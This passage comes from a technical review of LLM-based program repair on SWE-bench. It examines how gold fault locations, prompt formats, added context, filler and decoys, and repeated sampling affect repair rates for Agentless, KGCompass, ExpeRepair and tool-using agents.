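At least 133 of RGFL's 209 failures remained after every correction, but patch synthesis may not explain them all. Gold lines did not rescue 142 of the wrong-line bugs, so a better location, presented in this way, was not enough to repair them. Sepidband and colleagues lean toward attributing these failures to patch synthesis, although the result doesn't show that the model was unable to write a correct patch.

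The pipeline may have written a correct patch and then failed to choose it. RGFL's version of Agentless selects among its 40 patches using only the project's existing tests, without a test that reproduces the bug. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, selection without that test resolved 81 of the 126 bugs that had a passing patch, losing more than a third of the available repairs. GPT-4o wrote those patches, and the proportion could be quite different for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Running the benchmark's tests on all 40 patches for each remaining failure would show how many were selection errors, but the ablation doesn't include this count. Some of the remaining failures could also be due to Verified's 82 known defective tasks.

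Sepidband and colleagues reran only failures, which are a harder set than the benchmark as a whole, so the 19% rescue rate is weak evidence of how much gold lines would help on a typical bug. Rerunning only failures also cannot show whether gold locations would make some successful repairs fail. When Zhao and colleagues gave Agentless the gold locations for all 300 Lite bugs, it repaired 46 that it had missed before but failed on 9 that it had fixed. Some of RGFL's 291 successes might likewise have failed with gold locations, in which case the estimate of 324 to 367 repairs is too high.

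The experiment also lacks a comparison with a plain rerun of the same 209 bugs. In Al Mamun and Uddin's three runs with BLAgent, the best single run fixed 115 bugs, but the three together fixed 136 different bugs. Some of the repairs that Sepidband and colleagues attribute to gold locations therefore probably come from the extra attempt, and without a plain rerun there is no way to tell how many.

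## Three repair pipelines given the gold lines

In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao and colleagues ran Agentless, KGCompass and ExpeRepair on all 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, first unaided and then with the gold lines. All three pipelines used DeepSeek-V3, but KGCompass and ExpeRepair search differently from Agentless and give the model different material to work from.

### What each pipeline does with a location

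Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Software Repair via Repository-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, built KGCompass around a map of the project. The map links past issues and pull requests to the files, classes and functions they mention, and links the pieces of code to one another. KGCompass then scores every function f against the new issue:

S(f) = β^l(f) × (α × cos + (1 − α) × lev)

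Here cos measures how close the function and the issue are in meaning, lev measures how similar their text is character by character, and l(f) is the length of the shortest path between them on the map. With the values Yang and colleagues chose, β = 0.6 and α = 0.3, a function at distance 2 keeps 36% of its similarity score. KGCompass takes the 15 highest-scoring functions and asks the model for up to five more. The repair prompt contains the code of all these functions and the paths that connect them to the issue.

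A path can indicate how to fix a bug as well as where it is. In one SymPy bug, about printing matrix expressions, the path runs from the issue through an earlier pull request to the function `_print_MatAdd`. Comments along it suggest that this function should handle plus and minus signs as `_print_Add` does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a fix that failed on some expressions when it was given the right function without the path, but wrote a working fix when it had the path. Across the benchmark, adding paths raised the number of repairs from 102 to 108, an increase too small to prove much.

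*EXPEREPAIR* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the model choose suspicious files and then suspicious lines within them. One agent writes a test that reproduces the bug, and another writes patches and revises them after seeing the test results. The system also saves examples and general lessons from each bug and adds them to the prompts for later bugs in the same project. Giving it the location of one bug could therefore change its attempt at the next, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of each location in a bug-by-bug comparison.

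Each pipeline merged the gold lines with its own candidates using its usual rule, then built its usual prompt. DeepSeek-V3 therefore received three quite different prompts, although the pipelines got the same information about where to edit.

### Repairs gained and lost

| Pipeline | Repaired unaided | Repaired with gold lines | Wins | Losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 84 (28.0%) | 121 (40.3%) | 46 | 9 | 0.0000004 |
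| KGCompass | 88 (29.3%) | 129 (43.0%) | 54 | 13 | 0.0000004 |
| ExpeRepair | 98 (32.7%) | 117 (39.0%) | 43 | 24 | 0.03 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the first two gains. The evidence for ExpeRepair's gain is weaker, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 11.7 percentage points. Given the gold lines, ExpeRepair also failed to repair about a quarter of the bugs it had repaired without them.

Even with the gold lines, every pipeline failed on more than half of the bugs. Each pipeline fixed between 21% and 25% of the bugs it had failed on before. When Sepidband and colleagues corrected Agentless, using a different model and benchmark, the share was similar, between 16% and 36%.

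Some of the gain came from submitting patches for more bugs. Without the gold lines, Agentless submitted no patch for 45 bugs, KGCompass for 28 and ExpeRepair for 24. With them, those numbers fell to 2, 2 and 5. The completion rate, the share of bugs with a patch that the benchmark could test to the end, rose from 84.7% to 99.0% for Agentless, from 90.0% to 98.7% for KGCompass and from 92.0% to 98.0% for ExpeRepair.

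A related experiment suggests why a pipeline might produce no patch. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) gave models a fixed set of code snippets and asked for edits that quote the existing code and then give its replacement. They checked 38 cases in which DeepSeek-v4-pro had produced no usable patch, and in 20 of them the model had written an edit but misquoted the code in the prompt. As with Claude 2 in the original SWE-bench experiment, seeing the right code may help a model quote it as well as find the bug.

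Most of the gain, though, came from bugs for which the pipeline had submitted a wrong patch without the gold lines and a passing one with them. Only 17 of Agentless's 46 wins were on bugs for which it had previously submitted nothing, and the figures for the other two pipelines were 11 of 54 and 7 of 43.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison for two pipelines with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With the gold lines, Agentless rose from 74 repairs to 109, with 40 wins and 5 losses, and KGCompass rose from 55 to 126, with 78 wins and 7 losses. The gold lines therefore helped with both GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but the size of the benefit varied a lot. Without the gold lines, KGCompass repaired 33 fewer bugs with GPT-4.1 than with DeepSeek-V3, but when given the lines it repaired only three fewer.

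The KGCompass gains may be overstated because the unaided runs were weak. Zhao and colleagues reported 88 unaided repairs with DeepSeek-V3, while Yang and colleagues reported 110 on the same 300 bugs. Yang and colleagues also found the gold files among KGCompass's 20 candidate functions 84.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% of bugs in Zhao and colleagues' run. The two papers may count candidates differently, and the published run may have had other advantages. But compared with 110 unaided repairs, the gold lines would have added 19 repairs instead of 41.

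### The conditional repair rate compared with the rerun

Zhao and colleagues also recorded whether each pipeline had found the gold lines by itself. They counted a bug as located if the candidates overlapped with the lines the gold patch changes. With this record, we can predict the effect of perfect localization from the unaided run and then check the prediction.

Agentless repaired 38.1% of the bugs it had located and 1.2% of the others. Its overall rate was 28.0%, so the earlier formula gives:

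0.280 = P(L) × 0.381 + (1 − P(L)) × 0.012

Solving this gives P(L) = 0.73. Rounded to whole bugs, Agentless located 218 and repaired 83 of them, and it repaired one of the 82 it had not located. If it had located every bug and repaired the additional ones at the same rate as the 218, its resolved rate would have been 38.1%. With the gold lines, its resolved rate was 40.3%.

| | Agentless | KGCompass |
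|---|---|---|
| Repaired, among located bugs | 38.1% | 45.5% |
| Repaired, among other bugs | 1.2% | 17.1% |
| Implied share of bugs located | 73% | 43% |
| Predicted rate if all bugs were located | 38.1% | 45.5% |
| Measured rate with gold lines | 40.3% | 43.0% |

KGCompass's measured rate was slightly below the predicted rate, as expected if the bugs it missed were also harder to repair. Agentless's measured rate was slightly above its predicted rate. Both differences are small enough to be chance, since the 95% intervals for the measured rates are 34.9–46.0% for KGCompass and 37.5–48.7% for Agentless.

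The close match for Agentless is partly luck. The prediction assumes that the rerun changes nothing for bugs the pipeline had already located, but all nine of its losses were on such bugs. If all 46 wins had been on missed bugs, Agentless would have repaired 57% of those and only 34% of the bugs it had located by itself. Unless the missed bugs were easier to repair, at least 14 of the wins must have been on bugs it had already located. On those bugs the rerun supplied no missing location, though it may have added more gold lines where a fix had several parts. It also gave the model a different prompt and another attempt.

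KGCompass's 17.1% is puzzling because Agentless almost never produced a valid patch away from the gold lines on the same benchmark, though such patches are possible. KGCompass missed many bugs that Agentless found, so the bugs it missed may have been easier. The audit may also have overlooked some of the code in KGCompass's prompts, which contain whole functions.

ExpeRepair has to be left out because its figures are inconsistent. It repaired 34.8% of the bugs whose lines it located and none of the others, so its 98 repairs imply that it located about 282 bugs, or 94% of the benchmark. But locating the right lines requires having the right file, and the same audit found the gold file among ExpeRepair's candidates for only 85.3% of bugs, or 256.

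Agentless failed 216 times without being given the gold lines, and 135 of those failures were on bugs where it had found at least some of those lines itself. Al Mamun and Uddin's figure of 82% for location errors is not directly comparable, because they judged line errors by the finished patch rather than by the lines the model received.

### The same gold lines in a shared prompt

A pipeline's prompt contains much more than a location, so Zhao and colleagues tested how much the gains depended on the rest of the prompt. They gave all three pipelines the same repair wrapper, the software that runs the repair step around the model. In the first condition, they used each pipeline's own locations, and in the second, they added the gold lines. In the third, they also replaced each pipeline's prompt builder, which turns a list of locations into text for the model, with a shared one.

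| Pipeline | Shared wrapper, own locations | Shared wrapper, gold lines | Shared wrapper and builder, gold lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 35.7% | 37.0% | 51.0% |
| KGCompass | 17.0% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| ExpeRepair | 40.3% | 51.3% | 51.0% |

The identical figures in the last column are one result rather than three independent ones, because the pipelines differ little once they share the same locations, wrapper and prompt builder.

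Changing the wrapper had a large effect even without the gold lines or any other new information about where the bugs were. Agentless rose from 84 repairs in its normal form to 107, and ExpeRepair from 98 to 121, while KGCompass fell from 88 to 51. These changes are about as large as the gains from gold lines in the original experiment.

The gain from the gold lines depends on the starting point. Under the shared wrapper, they added 33.3 percentage points for KGCompass, 11.0 for ExpeRepair and 1.3 for Agentless. The Agentless gain is surprisingly small. Agentless had missed the gold lines for 82 bugs in its unaided run, and repairing those at its usual rate would have added about 10 points. Its prompt builder may have presented the gold lines badly, perhaps by mixing them with its own wrong candidates. With the shared builder and the same gold lines, the resolved rate rose another 14 points,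 or 42 bugs.

The experiment does not establish that prompt format accounts for all 42, because Zhao and colleagues did not run the shared builder with Agentless's own locations. The builder might have helped just as much with those locations, or it might have helped only because it displayed the gold lines clearly. Still, a small gain from gold lines, such as Agentless's 1.3 points, is poor evidence that the model cannot write the patch, since the same model repaired far more of the bugs when given the same locations in a different prompt.

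Other experiments have found similarly large effects from the way a system presents code or asks for an answer. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) tested a repair agent at Meta and compared three edit formats for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The model solved 53% of the bugs when it quoted the old code and then the new code, 30% with the standard patch format, and 26% with a format based on individual lines. An oracle experiment that used one of the weaker formats would count many of the extra failures as bad patch synthesis.

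Adkins and Trapaidze instead varied how the code was selected. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 12 snippets for each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified and let it answer once, without tools. When each snippet came from a different file, the snippets included the gold file for 87.8% of bugs, and the model repaired 39.2% of all 500. When several snippets could come from the same file, they included the gold file for only 80.6% of bugs, but the model repaired 46.8% of all 500. It repaired 73 bugs only with the second selection method and 35 only with the first.

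That result reflects more than format. The second arrangement had worse file localization but better line localization, because several snippets from one file are more likely to include the lines that need changing. It also gave the model more of the surrounding code. The effect reversed when Adkins and Trapaidze chose snippets with BM25, and they detected no effect when the model could open files itself.

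An agent that can read more code should depend less on its first prompt. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding agents and found that most differences between the agents were small. On the larger set of Verified tasks, eight of twelve comparisons ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. With Qwen3.8-27B, however, one agent trailed the others by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had reached the length limit. With another model and harder tasks, the same agent led one of the others by 14 points. Zhao and colleagues' results for pipelines may therefore not apply to agents, although format can still matter for particular combinations of agent, model and tasks.

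### Ten patches for each bug

To see how many failures came from an unlucky attempt or a poor choice of patch, Zhao and colleagues kept the gold lines and generated ten patches per bug with each pipeline. They counted a bug as solved if any of the ten passed the benchmark's tests.

| Pipeline with gold lines | Ordinary run | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 40.3% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
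| KGCompass | 43.0% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| ExpeRepair | 39.0% | 47.3% | 48.7% |

These rates are an upper limit on what better selection could achieve with these patches. A real repair system could not reach them by choosing among its patches, because choosing perfectly would require the hidden tests. With ten patches per bug, Agentless solved 32 more bugs than in its ordinary run. The other 147 bugs had no passing patch to select.

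Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra patches bring almost no benefit after the first five. But they used the test results to put the most productive samples first, which makes early gains look large and later ones small. In the order the pipelines generated the patches, the first five solved about 46% of bugs for Agentless and ExpeRepair and 51% for KGCompass. The next five added between 3 and 5 points, compared with the 1.3 to 1.7 points implied by the table.

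A more basic limitation of extra patches is that most of them repeat the same idea. When Zhao and colleagues grouped similar patches, the ten patches for a bug fell into fewer than two groups on average. If a DeepSeek-V3 patch was based on the wrong cause, generating another usually produced a different version of the same mistake.

### Useful context, filler and decoys

Some of the remaining bugs needed information that the gold lines don't contain. Zhao and colleagues took the finished prompts of Agentless and ExpeRepair, which already included the gold lines, and added context that the other pipelines had collected. A longer prompt can change the result whatever it contains, so they also tested each addition against filler with the same number of tokens and against decoys from the same project that resembled the useful context but had the wrong content for the bug.

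These are the shares of bugs solved by at least one of ten patches:

| Pipeline and source of added context | Nothing added | Useful context | Filler | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless + ExpeRepair | 51.0% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 47.3% |
| Agentless + KGCompass | 51.0% | 60.7% | 51.0% | 49.3% |
| Agentless + both | 51.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 21.0% |
| ExpeRepair + Agentless | 48.7% | 52.3% | 44.7% | 44.3% |
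| ExpeRepair + KGCompass | 48.7% | 57.7% | 46.0% | 43.3% |
| ExpeRepair + both | 48.7% | 59.0% | 45.0% | 41.7% |

Agentless solved 29 more bugs when given KGCompass's context, but no more when given the same amount of filler. The model could write correct patches for those bugs once it had more information, so it would be misleading to attribute its earlier failures to a simple inability to write code. Neither of the two smaller additions, from ExpeRepair to Agentless and the reverse, made a statistically significant difference compared with adding nothing.

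The filler control matters because length alone can reduce a model's accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded multiple-choice questions to 30,000 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model could still recite the necessary text exactly for 970 of 1,000 questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Other models lost accuracy even when the padding was only blank space. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, filler had almost no effect on Agentless's score but lowered ExpeRepair's by 2.7 to 4.0 points. Comparing the useful context with only an unpadded prompt would therefore have understated its value for ExpeRepair.

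Decoys were worse than filler in every row. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found the same pattern in a very different and much simpler task, where small models had to recall a number from a long text. One model stayed at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. Replacing the filler with wrong statements in the same form as the answer reduced its accuracy to between 11% and 21%.

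The most extreme decoy result should be read with some caution. When Agentless received decoys modelled on both other pipelines, it solved 63 bugs instead of 180 and produced empty patches for 257 instead of 41. The decoys may have misled the model about the bug or stopped it from producing a usable edit. Zhao and colleagues also had to truncate the decoys for 55% of bugs in that condition to match the token count, and code that stops abruptly could cause problems of its own.

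Adding more useful context didn't always help either. Agentless did no better with context from both pipelines than with KGCompass's alone. Zhao and colleagues point out that separate Agentless runs on each source together solved 196 bugs, while runs with both sources in the prompt solved 180. That comparison favours the separate runs, which had 20 patches per bug instead of 10. Still, combining the sources made some repairs less reliable. For 26 bugs, all ten patches worked with KGCompass's context alone, but only some worked with both sources.

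### Bugs that no pipeline repaired

The three pipelines often repaired different bugs. Without the gold lines, they repaired 139 between them, more than any one of them repaired with the gold lines. With the gold lines, they repaired 170 between them, and 199 when each pipeline wrote ten patches per bug. None of the 30 patches repaired any of the remaining 101 bugs, even though each pipeline had been told where the developers made their fix.

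The extra context made little difference to these bugs. The best single addition solved 6 of them, and all six additions together solved 14. Added context mostly helped with bugs that one of the other pipelines could already solve.

SymPy and Django account for 65 of the 101 bugs, and the rest come from nine other projects. Zhao and colleagues applied simple rules to Agentless's test logs to label the failures. The most common labels were "API misuse or runtime error", "incomplete fix", and "missing import or name". These are mostly mistakes in the patch itself, although a log shows only how a patch failed, not why the model wrote it. An incomplete fix could come from misunderstanding the bug, and a wrong API call from not having seen the relevant code.

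Some of the 101 tasks may be impossible to solve fairly, because Lite was never screened for unfair tasks the way Verified was.

A newer model could probably repair many of the others. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much later model from the same company, in three agents without internet access. Given no locations, it repaired between 81% and 84% of 445 Verified tasks, and between 20 and 27 of the 45 tasks rated hardest. Verified is a cleaner benchmark than Lite, and the agents could run code and try again, so the difference is not due to the model alone. But the success rate of about 40% with gold lines applies to DeepSeek-V3 in these three pipelines, and is weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail after finding the right code.

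## How much code to show around the gold location

Agentless repaired more bugs when Zhao and colleagues gave it another pipeline's context along with the gold lines, so a model sometimes needs to see code that it doesn't have to change. Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati, three members of the RGFL team, also studied the effect of context after their own experiment, in which Agentless still failed on most of the bugs whose locations they had corrected. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), they wrote 61 prompts for each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified and compared how many bugs each version repaired.

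### Sixty-one prompts for each bug

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, made one attempt with each prompt. It had no tools, so it couldn't open another file or run a test. One version of the prompt contained only the issue, and the other 60 also contained the full text of the gold files. Those 60 versions varied in three ways.

| Level | Options |
|---|---|
| Files | Gold files only; or also files that import them or that they import; or also files that a language model chose |
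| Elements (functions, classes, global variables) | None; gold elements; or also functions that call them or that they call; or also a model's choice |
| Lines | None; gold lines; or also ten lines on either side; or also lines that affect them or depend on them; or also a model's choice |

Three file options, four element options and five line options make 60 combinations. The prompt described the gold locations as confirmed places to edit and everything else as secondary. These are some of the results:

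| What the prompt contained besides the issue | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 (3.6%) |
| Gold files | 281 (56.2%) |
| Gold files and gold elements | 295 (59.0%) |
| Gold files, elements and lines | 299 (59.8%) |
| The same, with model-chosen files added | 312 (62.4%) |
| The same, with model-chosen files and elements added (best setting) | 317 (63.4%) |

The best prompt left 183 bugs unrepaired, even though it identified exactly which lines the developers had changed. The worst prompt that included code repaired 276 bugs, so the number of repaired bugs varied by at most 41 across the 60 settings.

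Some of that spread is noise. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on 70 Verified bugs with identical prompts and the model's randomness setting at zero, and 6 of the 70 outcomes changed. At that rate, about 43 outcomes would change between two identical runs on 500 bugs. Most of the changes would cancel out, so the two totals would typically differ by six or seven. But among 60 identical runs, the best would repair about 21 more bugs than the worst, which is half the spread that Sepidband and colleagues found. This is only a rough guide, because GPT-5-mini may be more or less consistent than Sonnet. The four repairs that gold lines add to gold elements in the table could easily be luck, and the best of the 60 settings probably had some luck too, so averages over many settings are safer to rely on.

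### What the 15-fold gain measures

Prompts that included files repaired 15 to 17 times as many bugs as the prompt without any, so Sepidband and colleagues call file-level localization the dominant factor in repair. But this comparison doesn't measure the value of better localization, because the baseline model has to edit code that isn't in its prompt. Its patch must quote the existing lines, so it can succeed only if the issue happens to quote them or the model guesses or remembers them. A system with poor localization would at least give the model some code, and often the right code.

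The useful comparison would be between gold files and files that a localization tool had predicted from the issue alone, which the study doesn't include. A rough estimate is possible, though, because Sepidband and colleagues say that recent tools find the right files for more than 90% of bugs. Suppose GPT-5-mini received the gold files for 90% of the bugs and repaired 56.2% of those, and repaired 3.6% of the rest:

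0.9 × 56.2% + 0.1 × 3.6% = 50.9%

Perfect file localization would then raise the resolved rate from 50.9% to 56.2%, a factor of 1.1. The gain would be smaller if the bugs with missed files were also harder to repair. File localization helped the models in the original SWE-bench paper more because BM25 found a gold file for only about a third of the tasks.

### Adding files that the developers didn't change

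Sepidband and colleagues tested whether other files help by comparing settings that differed only in their files. Each file option appears with the same 20 combinations of elements and lines, giving 20 matched pairs. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, to check whether the gains outweigh the losses by more than chance would explain.

| Files in the prompt | Average number of files | Average length in tokens | Average repairs over 20 settings |
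|---|---|---|---|
| Gold files only | 1.25 | 12,131 | 291 |
| Plus files linked by imports | 18.12 | 96,237 | 295 |
| Plus model-chosen files | 8.54 | 58,273 | 304.5 |

Files linked by imports added about four repairs on average (p = 0.03). Model-chosen files added about 13, or 2.7 percentage points, and did better than gold files alone in 19 of the 20 pairs (p = 0.00005). They also did better than import-linked files in 17 pairs, and their prompts were much shorter.

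Each setting involved a new attempt at every bug, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain an advantage that appears in 19 of the 20 pairs. The test is weaker evidence that the advantage extends to other bugs, because all 20 pairs use the same 500 bugs and the same extra files, and so resemble one experiment repeated 20 times more than 20 separate experiments.

The model-chosen files also had an advantage that a real system would lack. Sepidband and colleagues say that a model picked these files from the bug description, but the prompt they print shows that the model also received the gold files, elements and line ranges, and ranked the project's files partly by their relation to these. This didn't reveal the bug's location to GPT-5-mini, which had the gold files in every case. But a model that knows which line the developers changed can more easily pick the file that defines what the line should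 call. The 13 extra repairs are therefore an estimate of what supporting files add when the location is already known. A pipeline that predicted a wrong location would choose its supporting files around the wrong code.

It's also unclear how much of the file list the file-choosing model received. Its prompt was supposed to list every Python file in the project, but Sepidband and colleagues report an average prompt length of 549 tokens, which could list only a small part of the roughly 3,000 files in an average SWE-bench project.

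More files sometimes made the result worse. In one SymPy bug, a substitution crashed because `Mod.eval` called `gcd`, which raised an error for certain expressions. With import-linked files in the prompt, GPT-5-mini correctly made `Mod.eval` handle the error. With model-chosen files, it instead edited the polynomial library that raised the error, although the prompt still named the gold file as the place to edit. Seeing too much related code may have caused this, but with one attempt per prompt it could also be chance.

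### Pointing to functions and lines

The element and line settings added almost no code because every prompt already contained the complete gold files. They added lists of names and line numbers to show the model where to look in those files.

Naming the gold elements helped a little, adding 8 to 11 repairs on average across the five line options, depending on which files were in the prompt. Naming the gold lines made no difference on average. Sepidband and colleagues compared gold lines with no lines in 12 settings, and the changes ranged from 12 fewer repairs to 9 more. They give the average as −0.8, but the 12 changes in their table sum to zero.

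Longer lists of lines did slightly worse. Compared with naming no lines, adding the ten lines on either side led to about three fewer repairs on average, and adding lines related through variables and control flow led to nearly four fewer. Lines chosen by a model led to about one more. Sepidband and colleagues conclude that extra lines often harm repair, but they found no significant difference between gold lines and any of the longer lists (the p-values for harm were 0.14 for the ten-line window and 0.16 for the related lines).

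The experiment also tested only vaguer directions, not whether surrounding code is distracting, because the model read the same code whether the prompt listed 14 lines or 58. In Agentless, by contrast, the list of lines determines which code the model sees, so removing the ten lines on either side would take away information. Sepidband and colleagues recommend combining a broad choice of files with exact lines. With model-chosen files, gold lines led to 5 to 9 more repairs when the prompt also named elements, but 11 fewer when it didn't. With this much noise, these results only weakly support a general rule.

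In *A Study on the Impact of Fault localization Granularity*, Townsend, Pravin and colleagues (2026) replaced Agentless's search with gold locations, which they gave to the repair stage as files, functions or lines. On a small benchmark called SWE-Bench-Mini, function-level locations gave the highest repair rate overall, although the best level seemed to depend on the task. They describe the work as a proof of concept with preliminary findings. The findings are consistent with the small benefit that GPT-5-mini got from named elements, and with the Django fix that Agentless got wrong when the gold elements narrowed its view of the file.

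Other repair tools do best with exact lines. *Rethinking Automated Program Repair* (2026) tested ChatRepair and CodeCorrector with DeepSeek-V3.2 and up to ten rounds of repair. For both simple and complex bugs, repair rates fell as the supplied location became less precise. The gap between the techniques also changed. Techniques with similar repair rates given the exact lines can have very different rates given a vaguer location, so a ranking of repair tools may hold for only one granularity.

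### Removing the rest of the gold files

Sam-Bodden's main experiment held the gold files fixed and varied how much of them Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see. It used every Verified bug whose fix changes at least two files, except one whose gold patch failed its own tests. Sonnet wrote one answer without running any code and could retry up to twice if its edits didn't match the existing text.

| Code shown from the gold files | Average length in tokens | Repaired (of 70) |
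|---|---|---|
| Complete files | 25,426 | 19 |
| Code the developers edited, plus an outline of the rest | 8,629 | 23 |
| Code the developers edited, nothing else | 6,876 | 25 |

Showing only the edited code led to repairs for seven bugs that went unrepaired with complete files, while one bug was repaired only with complete files (p = 0.07). But the shorter prompt also reveals more of the location, as the trimmed files did in the original SWE-bench experiment. Sam-Bodden acknowledges this and does not claim that shorter prompts lead to more repairs. The two shorter prompts reveal the same location, so comparing them is fairer. Sam-Bodden had predicted that the outline would help, but four bugs were repaired only with it and six only without it.

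This doesn't necessarily contradict the benefit of extra files for GPT-5-mini, because Sam-Bodden removed unedited parts of the gold files, while Sepidband and colleagues added other files. A gain of 2.7 percentage points would also be only about two bugs out of 70, far too few for this experiment to detect.

The model still needs the actual code. In a separate test, Sam-Bodden wrote 45 questions about how 15 Python classes behave. Sonnet answered 27 correctly after reading the source code, but only 4 after reading a short summary of it and 6 after reading a list of function headings and their documentation. Summaries written by Sonnet were no better than those written by a model with 3 billion parameters. The test didn't involve writing patches, but a model that can't work out what a function does will struggle to fix it.

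*Skip the Compressor* (2026) compared several ways of filling a fixed-length prompt, using 300 issues and two model families. A few complete files led to more repairs than text shortened by deleting individual tokens, because the deletions altered lines that the patch had to quote. Complete files also did better than retrieved chunks of code, which often left out the files to edit. Adkins and Trapaidze found that chunks from the right file can also miss the right lines.

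### Hiding part of the needed code

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Explore*, tried to define the needed code by what successful agents had read. They collected 848 bugs, in ten programming languages, that strong models had solved at least twice. For each bug, they took the lines that all the successful runs had read. A model then proposed further lines that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The resulting "core regions" average 1,578 lines in 4.3 files per bug, while the final patches change an average of 1.4 files.

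To test whether the core regions were enough, Zhang and colleagues blanked out every other line in the project, which kept line numbers the same, and gave the result to one fixed agent. With all the core regions visible, the agent repaired 59.7% of 150 bugs, averaged over runs with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. With randomly chosen regions instead, it repaired 4.7%. Strong agents had already solved every one of these bugs with the whole project available, so the 40% of attempts that failed were on bugs current models can fix. Some of those attempts probably needed code outside the core regions, and others will have been unlucky or weaker.

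The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the core regions. In a second version, they filled the missing space with random code from elsewhere in the project. They ran both versions on 150 easier bugs and 150 harder ones.

On the easier bugs, the resolved rate stayed low with up to 50% of the core regions visible and jumped between 50% and 75%. Zhang and colleagues infer that a model needs several pieces of evidence together before it can write the fix. Random padding did little harm once 75% of the core regions were visible. With no core regions visible, padding lowered the resolved rate by 7 to 9 percentage points compared with showing no code. On the harder bugs, the amount of visible code made much less difference.

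The jump could occur even if models didn't need between half and three-quarters of the relevant code. Bugs have fewer than five core regions on average, and usually only one or two need editing. Suppose a bug has four core regions and the fix requires two particular ones. If the experimenters hide regions at random, both needed regions are visible in none of the cases at 25%, one in six at 50%, half at 75% and all at 100%. Repairs would rise late and steeply even if the other two regions were useless. Rounding could also produce a jump, since 75% of two regions is one and a half, and rounding up would reveal both.

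Memorization may affect the results when little or no code is shown. On the easier bugs, the models did worse with a quarter of the core regions than with no code, and the drop was larger for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can rely on memorized information when given no code, while partial code leads it to try reasoning from the fragments.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* reduces the lesson to "Filter less, read more." That advice is reasonable when the alternative is missing essential code. But the padding in this experiment was random code, which is probably easier to ignore than the decoys Zhao and colleagues used.

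### What a correct location has to include

Zhang and colleagues also had existing agents choose the code, limiting each to the five regions it ranked most relevant. Across the full benchmark, five general coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, found only 14% to 19% of the core lines. Yet on the 150 test bugs, their selections led to repair rates between 41% and 50%, not far below the 59.7% for the complete core regions. A search tool called CoSIL found 79% of the core lines, and its selections led to a repair rate of 59.3%. Most core lines are therefore unnecessary for most repairs, although some of the lines the general agents missed did matter.

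A search tool can find the code needed for a fix and still score low, as happened with one bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The function `fowlkes_mallows_score` multiplied two 32-bit integers, and the result was too large to store. The fix converts them to another number type first. The core regions are 21 lines around the end of this function and 5 lines of a test file. AutoCodeRover, another search tool, returned the whole function and nothing else. A model could write the fix from that alone, but it counts as finding only 38% of the core lines.

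To fix another bug correctly, the model needed information from code outside the gold file that the developers hadn't changed. Django's `in_bulk()` method looks up multiple records by a unique field, but it rejected fields that a project had made unique through a `UniqueConstraint`. Given only the gold file, GPT-5-mini wrote its own check of the table's constraints, which did not follow Django's rules for uniqueness. When the prompt also contained import-linked files, it used Django's existing property for this purpose, `total_unique_constraints`.

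*ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people mark the code needed for each fix, describes a related case in Requests, a Python library for web connections. Setting a header to `None` should remove it, but the library sent the word "None" instead. According to the benchmark's analysis of one agent's attempt, the problem was that the agent retrieved incomplete information about how the relevant class behaves.

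For a model without tools, a correct location must include the exact text of every place that needs editing. For some bugs, it must also include code elsewhere that determines what the edit should be. A gold patch records only the places the developers edited, so an experiment that supplies nothing else will count some failures caused by missing information as failures of patch synthesis. The Django failure would be one of them. An agent that can search the project could have found `total_unique_constraints`, so these results may not carry over to agents with tools. Shi and colleagues compared gold files with gold functions for such agents.

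## Agents with tools told which files to change

For an agent that can search a project, open files and run code, the gold location is only a hint about where to start, since the unaided run already includes whatever the agent's own search finds. The hint can help with a bug whose file the agent would never have found, or save effort when the agent would have found the file eventually.

### How much work comes before the first edit

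*SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) measured how much effort agents might save if they were told which files to change. It ran five models in two widely used agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. On average, the agents spent 18.5 turns, or 48% of the total, before their first patch. (The paper's detailed table gives an average of 22 turns.) These turns used only about a quarter of the tokens, because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model on every turn, so later turns use more tokens.

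Tamoyan and colleagues call this phase localization, but it covers everything before the first change to the source code, including reading the existing tests and writing a script to reproduce the bug. Their localizer, also called SHERLOC, gives the agent a likely location, a cause and an idea for the fix. With these in the prompt, the agents still used about half as many tokens before their first edit as they did without them. They used some of those tokens to search further after a wrong suggestion, but much of the phase is probably checking and preparation that they would need to do even if given the correct location.

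Unaided agents also find the right file fairly often. In SWE-agent, the first source file in MiniMax-M2.5's patch was a gold file for 90% of bugs. The figure for Qwen3-Coder-Next was 56%, but that model changed no existing source file in 195 of its 500 runs. When it did change one, it chose a gold file 92% of the time. Telling an agent which files to change might not help much in runs where it never starts editing.

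### Gold files as a hint

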